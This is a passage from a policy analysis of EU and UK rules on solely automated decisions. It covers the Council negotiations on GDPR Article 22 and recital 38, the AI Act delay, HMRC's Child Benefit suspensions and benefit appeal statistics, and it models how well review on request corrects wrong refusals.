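Cyprus chaired the talks until the end of June because it held the Council's rotating six-month presidency. Its first compromise text on the GDPR, dated 20 February, came ten days after the data protection authorities advised keeping the ban. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) lists the change to the "architecture of Article 22" among the amendments that Cyprus appeared to have removed. In *The Digital Omnibus*, EDRi took this as a sign that policymakers were listening to campaigners, academics and regulators. Article 22 would have stayed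 as it was if the governments had stopped there.

In April, Cyprus restored part of the change. It circulated the Council of the EU's *Presidency revised compromise text* (2026) on 15 April and explained it two days later in the Council of the EU's *Explanatory note accompanying the Presidency compromise text* (2026). At the request of "several delegations", which it did not name, the new version kept a prohibition with limited exemptions and the "rights-based nature" of the existing article. But recital 38 would clarify that a company relying on the contract exception does not have to show that only a machine could take the decision.

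The Commission had put this point in both the article and recital 38. In its note, Cyprus presents it only as a clarification in the recital, which suggests that Cyprus meant to remove it from the article. EDRi praised a draft that made no change, so its praise doesn't fully apply to the April version.

### The wording of the May draft

The Council's draft of 21 May replaces all of Article 22. Like the current article, it opens with the data subject's right not to be subject to a solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects. The word "unless" then introduces the exceptions for contracts, authorising laws and explicit consent. The safeguards and the rule on special category data follow in renumbered paragraphs, and the renumbering corrects the Commission's mistaken cross-references.

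The governments went back to the language of a right instead of using the data protection authorities' recommended wording, under which such decisions "shall not be based solely on" automated processing. The language of a right had caused the long dispute about whether Article 22 was a ban, but a company could hardly reopen that dispute now, because the CJEU has read the same words as a prohibition and Cyprus's note uses that term too.

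A less obvious change in the May draft is that the contract exception applies only if "such processing", meaning the automated processing, is necessary for a contract, whereas the current article requires only that "the decision" be necessary. Under the current wording and the Commission's, a lender could argue that the decision whether to lend is always necessary. It is much harder to argue that automated processing is always necessary, because banks lent money for centuries without it.

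The new phrase also resembles wording in Article 6 of the GDPR, which lets a company use personal data if the processing is necessary for a contract. In a 2023 case about Meta, the CJEU held that the processing must be objectively indispensable to the contract and that the company must show it had no workable, less intrusive alternative. If the CJEU applied the same test to Article 22, the contract exception would be at least as narrow as the Article 29 Working Party thought it was. Cyprus probably did not intend this, since it said its text would make the exception easier to apply.

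### What a recital can do

A recital gives the reasons for a law and is not itself a rule. The CJEU has long held that a recital cannot justify departing from an article, or reading the article in a way that clearly contradicts its wording. However, judges often turn to recitals when an article is ambiguous. The Working Party relied on recital 71 when it concluded that Article 22 was a ban. The same recital mentions a right to an explanation, but people could not rely on that right until the CJEU found a basis for it in Article 15.

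Recital 38 could influence judges because it deals with the word "necessary", which the GDPR does not define. A judge who follows the recital would be choosing between possible meanings of the article without contradicting it. But if the recital and the article conflict, the article prevails.

The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a draft dated 22 June, states the individual's right at the start of recital 38. The recital then makes the Commission's point that a controller may automate a decision even though it "could also be taken by a human". The data protection authorities had wanted to add the words "automated or not" so that controllers would have to consider using a person, but neither the May nor the June version includes them.

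If the small lender that receives 15 loan applications a month automates its decisions, a rejected applicant might sue. Under the May wording, the lender would have to show that automated processing was necessary for the contract. The applicant could argue that it was not, because the lender has a loan officer who can read every application. The lender could reply that, under recital 38, the availability of a human does not prevent automation.

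A court could accept that answer and still rule against the lender. Under Recital 38, the applicant could not win merely because a human could have made the decision, but the lender would still need a positive reason for automating, such as receiving more applications than its staff could handle. This lender has no such reason. A more lenient court might read the recital as making human alternatives irrelevant, and accept the speed of software as a sufficient reason. The article's reference to "such processing" makes the stricter reading more likely, but the recital would give the lender a respectable argument that it does not have today.

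The lender's chances would improve considerably if the negotiators put the Commission's 14-word clause back into Article 22. A court could not then treat the point as only an aid to interpretation, although it would still have to decide what "necessary" meant.

Recital 38 would also be easy to overlook. It belongs to the omnibus, so a manager who looked up Article 22 and the GDPR's own recitals would not find it. Large companies with specialist lawyers would know about it, but many of the small firms that the omnibus is supposed to help would not.

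Critics of regulation see the use of recitals as a retreat. *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), a post on the law and economics blog Truth on the Market, complains that what was left of several GDPR reforms had "largely migrated into recitals and EDPB guidance". This is a fair complaint for a business that wants certainty before it buys a new system, but the uncertainty also gives some protection to people whose applications the system will reject.

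EDRi had warned in March that the Commission's looser necessity test could make automation the default in employment, credit and access to services, and reduce human intervention to a formality. The warning still applies to recital 38, but with less force, because an employer would be taking a risk if it reorganised its hiring based on a recital.

### Access requests and complaints

Other changes in the May draft could affect people who challenge automated decisions. The governments had already replaced the Commission's broad limit on access requests with a test of abusive intention. In May, they added an example of abuse to the recital on that test: a request made "with the intention to adversely affect a judicial procedure". A driver who asks a platform for her data to use in court is trying to affect a judicial procedure, though not necessarily adversely. The platform might use the example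 to delay her, but it would have to prove what she intended.

The governments also wanted to extend the test of abusive intention to complaints, so that a data protection authority could refuse a complaint, or charge a fee, if the complainant had such an intention. The GDPR already allows this for complaints that are manifestly unfounded or excessive. The change should not cause problems for someone with a real grievance, but it would give a company under investigation a new reason to attack the motives of a union or campaign group that had helped people complain. The Dutch fine on Uber, for example, began with a complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers.

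The May text was more protective on the duty to give people information. Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* reports that the text ruled out the Commission's exemption for some small businesses in employment and in dealings with public authorities. The Commission had already excluded controllers that make automated decisions from that exemption, so the revision mainly helps people whose employer or benefit office claims that a human makes the decisions.

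### What individual governments wanted

The governments spent much of their time on the definition of personal data. The Commission had proposed that information should not count as personal for a company that cannot identify the person concerned, even if another company can. Most governments supported dropping this change, according to the Council of the EU's explanatory note of April. The Czech Republic preferred to clarify the definition in a different way, without reducing legal certainty, according to the Council's *Omnibus VII* (2026).

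This dispute matters for automated decisions because Article 22 applies only to the use of personal data. For example, a bank might send a scoring firm details of loan applicants under code numbers, with only the bank knowing the names. Under the Commission's definition, the firm could argue that it held no personal data, so its scores fell outside the GDPR and the duties that the SCHUFA judgment imposed on credit agencies. The CJEU accepted in 2025 that coded data are not always personal for the company that receives them, so this argument might already succeed in some cases, but the Commission's wording would have made it easier.

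Germany proposed a more radical change in January. In comments included in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), it suggested taking small and medium-sized enterprises, low-risk data processing and some non-commercial activities out of the GDPR, as far as the EU treaties and international law allowed. If the exclusion had covered small companies whatever they did with data, the lender with 15 applications would no longer have needed an exception to Article 22 or had to offer a human review. A complete exclusion might not have survived in court, because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects personal data, and the May draft did not include one.

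By June, Article 22 was apparently no longer a major point of disagreement. When the member states' ambassadors discussed the omnibus on 8 June, Cyprus needed guidance on trade secrets, a proposed automatic signal for refusing cookies, and how countries should collect reports of cyber incidents. Cyprus did not mention automated decisions in its account of the discussion.

### The postponement in June

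The Council's draft mandate was on the agenda for the ambassadors' meeting of 26 June, but the vote did not take place. According to *Digital Omnibus: Council Negotiations Postponed*, by the Czech technology association AAVIT (2026), Germany led a group of eight governments that asked for more time to assess the package. The others were Austria, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Italy, Poland, Portugal and Sweden. Together they have about half the EU's population. Under the usual voting rules, four countries with more than 35 per cent of the population can block a decision, so the Cypriot presidency could not have gone ahead without them.

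Many businesses wanted the delay because they thought the governments had removed too much from the Commission's proposal. AAVIT welcomed the delay on behalf of more than 30 associations that had signed a joint appeal. FEDMA, the European data and marketing federation, argued in its 24 June statement *Keep the Digital Omnibus true to its promise* (2026) that speed "must not come at the expense of EU competitiveness". Svenskt Näringsliv, the Swedish employers' confederation, said in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* that the Council was backing away from simplification and that the omnibus had taken a step in entirely the wrong direction.

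National leaders had asked in March for agreement on all the pending omnibus packages by the end of 2026, which put pressure on the governments to finish quickly. Business groups, though they were calling for competitiveness, preferred a slower negotiation that might produce a more far-reaching law.

### The mandate of 21 October

Ireland took over the presidency in July and secured an agreement on 21 October, which the governments announced in *Council agrees position to simplify data protection, privacy and cyber reporting rules* (Council of the EU, 2026). The Irish minister Helen McEntee said the agreement would simplify the rules while "maintaining high standards for data privacy and citizens' rights" (The Brussels Times, *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*, 2026).

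The mandate, document ST 14756/26, keeps the existing definition of personal data and adds rules on pseudonymisation, which means replacing names and other identifiers with codes. It also covers AI training and cookies (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). The governments had four months to revise the June draft, so the details of its wording on automated decisions may have changed.

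Reactions to the mandate focused on AI training. In *AI* (2026), the campaign group noyb accused the governments of approving a "digital expropriation" of Europeans for the benefit of AI companies and of creating massive loopholes in the GDPR. In *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), a report for the German site netzpolitik.org, Rudl wrote that the governments wanted to protect trade secrets, weaken data protection and release personal data for AI training. He expected the position to cause controversy.

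The provisions on AI training concern the data a company may use to build a system, so they would affect Article 22 only indirectly. A company that had lawfully trained a hiring model on personal data would still need an Article 22 exception before letting the model reject applicants by itself. But if more companies can build such models cheaply, more will want to use them.

By spring 2026, digital rights groups had won back most of what they wanted on automated decisions under Article 22, and businesses had only a recital. The EU's deregulation programme as a whole satisfied neither side. *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (Stan, 2026) reported in July that industry found it too slow and digital rights groups thought it went too far.

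### Parliament's draft and amendments

Parliament's civil liberties and industry committees, which share responsibility for the omnibus, published a joint draft report on 25 June. It largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier civil liberties draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). This suggests the members leading the work were also unwilling to accept the Commission's version of Article 22. The industry committee's agreement to the joint text is significant because that committee might have been expected to resist.

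Other members can propose changes to a draft report before the committees vote, and they tabled more than 1,000 amendments on the GDPR and electronic privacy. The campaign group noyb analysed these for its *Ranking* (2026). GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, a website that grades the amendments, gives the Greens a score of plus 17, and the Socialists and the Left plus 12 each. The scores appear to be the number of amendments that strengthen privacy minus the number that weaken it. The Socialists, for example, have 37 that strengthen it, 25 that weaken it and 105 in between.

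These scores are campaigners' judgements and cover every part of the GDPR that members tried to amend, so they cannot show whether a majority would support a looser contract exception. But the Socialists' figures suggest that even groups with a good overall score contain members who want weaker rules on some points.

Parliament was expected to adopt its position in February 2027, two months after the national leaders' deadline. If Parliament also keeps the prohibition, the Commission will have little chance of restoring its own opening to Article 22, because it has no vote on the final text. The negotiators would then have to agree on the contract exception. Parliament could accept recital 38, try to add "automated or not", or remove the recital. It could also concede on Article 22 in return for concessions on AI training or cookies, which seem to matter more to both sides.

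### The plan for the police directive

The omnibus would not amend the police directive, but recitals 41 and 43 set out a plan to bring the directive into line afterwards. The changes should take effect as close as possible to the date the GDPR amendments start to apply. The Commission would first have to propose another law, Parliament and the Council would have to agree to it, and each member state would then have to change its national legislation.

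How much this would change the limits on automated police decisions depends on which version of Article 22 becomes law. If the Commission's text passed, the Commission could cite consistency as a reason to replace the police ban with a list of conditions under which automation is allowed. It could not make that argument under the governments' version, which still prohibits these decisions. Recital 38 would also be irrelevant, because the police directive contains no contract exception.

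Changes to access requests could matter more for policing. The directive already lets police refuse requests that are manifestly unfounded or excessive. Alignment could add the test of abusive intention, for which the May draft gives the example of a "deliberate intention to adversely affect and burden public authorities". A campaign group that helped hundreds of people ask whether software had put them on a watch list might face that accusation. Police can already withhold much information from suspects, so another ground for refusal would make automated decisions even harder to discover.

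### The delay to the AI Act

The other half of the Commission's package, which amended the AI Act, moved much faster. Negotiators reached a provisional agreement in early May, and EU ambassadors approved it on 13 May (Agence Europe, *EU ambassadors approve provisional agreement on AI Omnibus package*, 2026). Parliament voted for it on 16 June (European Parliament, *AI Act*, 2026), less than seven months after the Commission proposed it. The Council was due to approve it on 29 June.

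The AI Act imposes special duties on high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, credit scoring, public benefits and policing. The amendment postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2027, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Legislators moved quickly partly because the first duties would otherwise have taken effect in August 2026. The Commission had argued that companies could not prepare properly because the technical standards were late.

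Human oversight is one of the postponed duties. Developers must design a high-risk system so that people can understand its limits, notice when they are relying on it too much, and override or stop it. The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Baroness Jones proposed a very similar standard for human reviewers in Britain when she was in opposition.

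Oversight under the AI Act does not require a person to take every decision. A bank could comply by having trained staff monitor its scoring system and step in when something looked wrong, while the software refused individual loans. The bank would still need an exception under Article 22 for those refusals. The postponement therefore does not legalise any solely automated decision that was unlawful before.

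The delay has more effect on decisions that fall outside Article 22 because a person is involved. Advisers in the Austrian employment service could correct the algorithm's estimates, and a court accepted that this took the system outside the ban. The AI Act's duties would apply whether or not a decision is solely automated. An organisation using a high-risk system would have to give its staff the training and authority to disagree with the system's output, and the developer would have to make that output understandable to them. Until December 2027, people assessed by such systems must rely on the more general rules of the GDPR and national law.

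Some systems may never have to meet the new duties. The AI Act generally exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the duties begin, unless their developers later change the design significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply, but have a longer deadline. If the exemption follows the new start date, a private employer that buys recruitment software in early 2027 could keep using it to rank applicants after the 16-month postponement ends, without the oversight the Act was meant to guarantee.

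## Whether review on request can replace a human decision-maker

The UK's new rules, and EU law where the contract exception applies, often let software refuse people without human review unless they ask for it. How much people lose as a result depends on how good the human decision would have been and on how many of the people wrongly refused ask for a review.

### People who decide with a machine's advice

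*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports a large experiment by the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, on professionals who decide with the help of software. The researchers first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. The applicants added up numbers against the clock, as a stand-in for job performance, and decided how much of a small loan to repay. The researchers then trained software to predict who would do well. A "fair" version used age, education, income and an interview score. A "generic" version also used gender and nationality, and it strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

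In the summer of 2023, 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking each saw 12 pairs of these applicants and chose one from each pair. Of the participants, 460 decided alone, 474 received advice from the fair software and 477 received advice from the generic software. The researchers warned the last group that relying on the advice might lead them to discriminate. Participants earned more if the applicant they chose had performed well.

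Participants mostly ignored the software. Even when it graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. They were no more likely to follow the fair software than the generic software, which was discriminatory. Yet the advice still changed whom they favoured. Participants who decided alone tended to prefer women, but this preference disappeared with the fair software and became a preference for men with the generic software. The generic software also led participants to discriminate against Italians, while the fair software did not reduce nationality bias.

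So these reviewers used their own judgement, but they still let the software's bias affect their decisions after a warning. Most would have earned more by always following the software's advice, and those who received advice earned no more than those who didn't. The EU Policy Lab (2025), which summarised the study for the Commission, concluded that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

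The 55 per cent figure is weak evidence of how often a bank employee would overrule a score. Participants compared two strangers on six facts, with no backlog, no manager and no answer already filled in. A clerk with 200 refusals to approve in a morning may behave quite differently. The comparison between the groups is more useful, because everyone did the same task and only the advice differed.

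In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals described pressures that training and formal authority would not remove. They put their company's interests before their own view of what was fair. They wanted guidance on when to override the software, and said they seldom learned whether a decision had turned out right. That feedback is hard to provide in hiring, because nobody finds out how the rejected applicants would have performed. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), a legal paper, adds that people may disagree about what a fair outcome would have been, which makes it hard to show that a machine unduly influenced a reviewer.

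These findings weaken the case for a human decision at the start. They also weaken the case for review on request, because the later reviewer usually sees the software's answer too. One advantage of later review is that the person affected can explain what the software got wrong. The experiment doesn't show how much this helps, because nobody in it heard from an applicant.

### When staff approved every suspension

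Between August and October 2025, the UK tax authority, HMRC, suspended Child Benefit for 23,794 people after a computer match with Home Office flight records suggested they had left the country. According to the National Audit Office's report *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), HMRC said it had not used automated decision-making because staff followed guidance and suspended each payment manually. If the staff's involvement was meaningful, Article 22, which was still in force, did not apply.

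In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff first checked payroll records for signs that the person was still working in the UK, and dropped 12 per cent of the matches. Those staff were not available for the full exercise, so HMRC used temporary workers. It thought the check was too complicated for them and moved it to the end of the process. People lost their payments because they had cancelled a trip or come home by ferry. Residents of Northern Ireland lost theirs because they had flown out of the UK and returned across the Irish border.

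HMRC's chief executive, Marks (2026), told the Treasury Committee that by July 2026 HMRC had closed about 23,700 of the cases and confirmed that 14,400 of the claimants, or 61 per cent, were entitled to the benefit. A suspension was only the start of an enquiry, so this is not quite the error rate of a final decision, though the distinction would have mattered little to a family whose payments had stopped. The pilot had also caught many eligible people. On the National Audit Office's figures, 54 per cent of the matches in the pilot turned out to be ineligible, compared with 38 per cent in the full exercise. HMRC later let people confirm their eligibility by telephone, which was easier than producing documents and may explain part of the gap.

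Having a person approve each suspension did little for these claimants. The payroll check helped them more, because it gave staff evidence missing from the flight data. At the end of October, HMRC brought back a simpler version of the check and automatically restored 5,327 payments, 22 per cent of the total, without requiring those people to prove anything.

Everyone else had to respond, and HMRC ended the payments of people who didn't. It sent travellers to most European countries a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions, and it handled over 22,500 calls. As of January 2026, 5,600 claimants had not answered letters or calls and HMRC deemed them to have left the country, according to PublicTechnology's *HMRC restores 17,000 child benefit claims after data sharing bungle* (2026). Many of them probably had left, but parents who had moved house or couldn't cope with the form would probably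 not have replied either.

Few people formally challenged the outcome. At the end of April, HMRC classed some 9,500 people as ineligible and had received about 300 requests for reconsideration, so roughly 3 per cent had asked. Some evidently succeeded, because the number classed as ineligible fell by about 300 between March and July, by HMRC's count. Nobody knows how many of those who did not ask would have succeeded.

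### How many people challenge a decision

No British regulator or company appears to publish figures on how often people contest solely automated decisions, or how often they succeed. The closest large set of figures covers Personal Independence Payment (PIP), a disability benefit. Officials decide PIP claims after a health assessment, so the figures show how people respond to an official refusal, not how accurate software is.

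A claimant who disagrees with a PIP decision must first ask the DWP to reconsider it, and can then appeal to an independent tribunal. DWP's *Personal Independence Payment* (2026) follows 3.6 million first decisions made after an assessment between 2021 and 2025:

| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Claimants asked for reconsideration | 20% of first decisions |
| The DWP changed the award on reconsideration | 16% of completed reconsiderations |
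| Claimants appealed | 7% of first decisions |
| The DWP gave way before the hearing | 19% of appeals |
| The tribunal ruled for the claimant | 65% of decisions that reached a hearing |
| The tribunal overturned the first decision | 3% of first decisions |

Together, the three ways of winning changed roughly 7 per cent of first decisions. The final share will be a little higher, because some of the most recent cases are unfinished. Officials made all of these first decisions, which is a reason not to treat a human decision as the gold standard.

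Article 22C gives people a review by the organisation that refused them, which is much closer to the DWP's reconsideration than to a tribunal. The gap between the 16 per cent and the 65 per cent is therefore relevant, although the two rates are not directly comparable, since people with weak cases may give up after the first stage and the DWP corrects some decisions before a hearing. Even so, a company's own reviewer will probably reverse fewer refusals than a tribunal would.

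The tribunal's overturn rate does not measure how often officials make errors either. Judges overturn decisions for various reasons, including evidence that the claimant gives in person at the hearing, according to a Ministry of Justice answer recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Ministry of Justice*. An official may therefore have decided correctly on the papers and still reached the wrong result. This supports giving claimants a hearing. In Northern Ireland, 58.2 per cent of those who had an oral hearing in 2025–26 succeeded, a higher rate than for appeals without one, according to Law Centre NI's *A Breakdown of the Social Security Appeal Statistics*, although claimants with stronger cases may be more willing to attend.

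Claimants who give up are harder to study. *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making*, a report by the law reform charity JUSTICE and the Administrative Justice Council, counted 780,000 PIP awards that the DWP left unchanged on reconsideration between 2013 and 2020. Only 360,000 of those claimants appealed, although 67 per cent of the appeals that reached a hearing succeeded. The report took this as a sign that many others had also received a wrong decision. That seems likely, but how many is unknown. If only one in four of the 420,000 who did not appeal would have won, 105,000 people went without money they were owed.

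Witnesses told JUSTICE and AJC that people who lose a benefit often apply for another one instead of appealing. Confusion and fatigue were a particular problem for claimants with mental health conditions or learning disabilities. Psychiatric disorders are the main condition in 40 per cent of PIP assessments.

Claimants have also become less likely to challenge decisions. Rizzotti and Tomlinson (2026), in *What is driving increases in tribunal backlogs?*, compared the financial years 2019–20 and 2025–26. Requests for reconsideration fell from 42 to 32 for every 100 decisions, and appeals from 52 to 44 for every 100 unsuccessful reconsiderations. The success rate at the tribunal fell from 76 to 65 per cent. Their rates are higher than the DWP's because they compare all the cases in a given year, including refusals without an assessment, rather than following the same people through each stage.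 They say that nobody knows how those who dropped out would have fared. Reconsideration may screen out weak cases, deter people with good ones, or both.

*Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026) reports 46,000 new benefit appeals between April and June 2026, 55 per cent more than a year earlier. Claimants won 67 per cent of PIP hearings and 45 per cent of Universal Credit hearings. The average case took 37 weeks, so even a successful claimant may have gone most of a year without the money.

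A company's review should be quicker and simpler than that. But someone refused a loan can try another lender, and a rejected job applicant can apply for other jobs. Both probably have less reason to contest a refusal than someone who needs a disability benefit to live on. Under Article 22C, they must also ask the firm that turned them down to review its own decision, with no tribunal to appeal to afterwards.

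### The errors left standing

An example with invented numbers shows how much review on request depends on the share of people who contest. Suppose a lender's software refuses 100,000 people and 10 per cent of the refusals are wrong, so 10,000 people should have had a loan. If 20 per cent of them ask for a review, the lender's staff look at 2,000 wrong refusals. If the staff reverse half of those, 1,000 people get their loan and the other 9,000 do not.

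The number of wrong refusals left after review is N × e × (1 − c × s), where N is the number of refusals, e is the share that are wrong, c is the share of wrongly refused people who contest, and s is the share of those contesting who succeed. Review corrects a fraction c × s of the wrong refusals, which is 10 per cent in this example.

The table compares this lender with four others, each of which also refuses 100,000 people.

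| Invented lender | Wrong refusals | Corrected | Left standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 10% wrong; 20% contest and half succeed | 10,000 | 1,000 | 9,000 |
| The same software; 60% contest and 80% succeed | 10,000 | 4,800 | 5,200 |
| Better software, 4% wrong; 20% contest and half succeed | 4,000 | 400 | 3,600 |
| Employees study every case, 7% wrong; no review | 7,000 | 0 | 7,000 |
| Software, 10% wrong; an employee approves each refusal and catches one error in 50; no review | 10,000 | 200 | 9,800 |

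Human decision-makers leave fewer errors than the first lender's software and review process together, as long as less than 9 per cent of their refusals are wrong. They only have to be slightly better than the software alone, because the review corrects so few of its errors. Reviewers who reverse half of the wrong refusals they see can halve the errors only if every wrongly refused person contests the decision.

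The result depends much more on the quality of the first decision than on the review. Cutting the software's error rate from 10 to 9 per cent would help as many people as the first lender's whole review process. This supports Thouvenin and colleagues, who wanted lawmakers to regulate quality directly. It supports the British reform less, because Articles 22A to 22D set no standard of accuracy for the first decision.

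The calculation also doesn't show who is left with the errors. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 wrongly refused people have a condition that makes forms and disputes difficult, and only 4 per cent of them contest, compared with 24 per cent of the others. There are still 2,000 requests and 1,000 corrections, but 98 per cent of the errors against the first group remain, compared with 88 per cent for everyone else. A human who decides every case at the start may treat these people badly too, but they don't have to contest a decision to have a human consider their case.

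The calculation leaves out wrongly granted loans, which can also hurt borrowers. It also counts a corrected refusal as harmless, although the borrower may have lost a house or a van while waiting.

### The case against requiring a human

The last two lenders in the table both involve a person in every refusal, but only one has staff who make the decisions. Opponents of a human-decision rule argue that it mostly leads to staff approving automated decisions rather than making their own. Deciding properly takes a lender hours of work, while approving a list takes minutes, and an outsider can hardly tell the difference. Uber's reviewers in Kraków and HMRC's temporary staff are examples of what an organisation may do when it wants a human in the process but cannot, or would rather not, pay for a thorough review.

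People can also be worse off when an employee approves a decision in name only than when the decision is openly automated. If an organisation successfully claims that the employee made the decision, the person affected loses the Article 22C safeguards, including the right to a review. Child Benefit claimants could still use the separate appeal rights in benefits law, but rejected job applicants have no general right of appeal, so the employer may offer them no review at all.

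Review on request also directs human attention to cases where someone has given a reason for it. Suppose a lender's employees spend two minutes on each of 100,000 refusals, or about 3,300 hours in total. If the lender automated the refusals and 5,000 people asked for a review, the same hours would allow 40 minutes for each of them, enough to read the file and telephone the applicant. Unlike an employee doing a two-minute check, the reviewer would also know what the applicant thought was wrong.

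Finally, the software may make better decisions than people do. Most participants in the Joint Research Centre's experiment would have done better if they had followed the software every time. An organisation can also test software on thousands of past cases and correct a fault for everyone once it finds one, as HMRC did when it ran the payroll check and restored 5,327 payments. It can't test and correct the unrecorded habits of 50 loan officers in the same way. In the table, the lender with accurate software and an ordinary review leaves about half as many errors as the lender whose employees study every case.

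I find no good answer to this argument where the alternative really is a clerk who approves everything.

But it compares careful automation with careless human decision-makers. The British rules don't require the software to be accurate or the reviewers to have 40 minutes, and a lender that saves 3,300 hours of staff time may prefer to keep the money rather than spend it on either. Without published error rates, an applicant cannot tell whether her lender is the best or the worst in the table.

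The argument also leaves out a middle option, in which a lender could automate the clear cases and have an employee decide the doubtful ones before refusing anyone. HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, examined how people and software work together in lending and called human judgement indispensable in ambiguous cases. Its case study cannot show how many errors the middle option would prevent, but this option would direct staff time to difficult cases without relying on applicants to complain.

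A real appeal is also expensive. Rizzotti and Tomlinson estimate that if everyone who asked the DWP to reconsider a PIP decision had gone straight to the tribunal, the tribunal would have received at least three times as many appeals. They call this an upper bound, but the tribunal already has a backlog of 129,000 benefit cases. An organisation that made its reviews thorough and easy to request would lose part of what it saved by automating.

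### Asking before the decision takes effect

When HMRC restarted its Child Benefit checks in March 2026, it changed the process so that staff look at payroll records first and claimants have a month to show that they live in the UK before it suspends their payments. Marks reported that claimants were ineligible in almost half of the roughly 650 new cases HMRC had closed by late July. The data therefore still flagged many people who were entitled to the benefit, but they kept their payments while they responded.

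HMRC's delay is close to the one the Commission wanted for loan refusals in 1992, but neither Article 22 nor Article 22C requires a delay. It doesn't help people who never reply, and it means HMRC pays some ineligible claimants for an extra month. A delay would usually be less of a burden for a lender or employer, since they would only be holding back a refusal.
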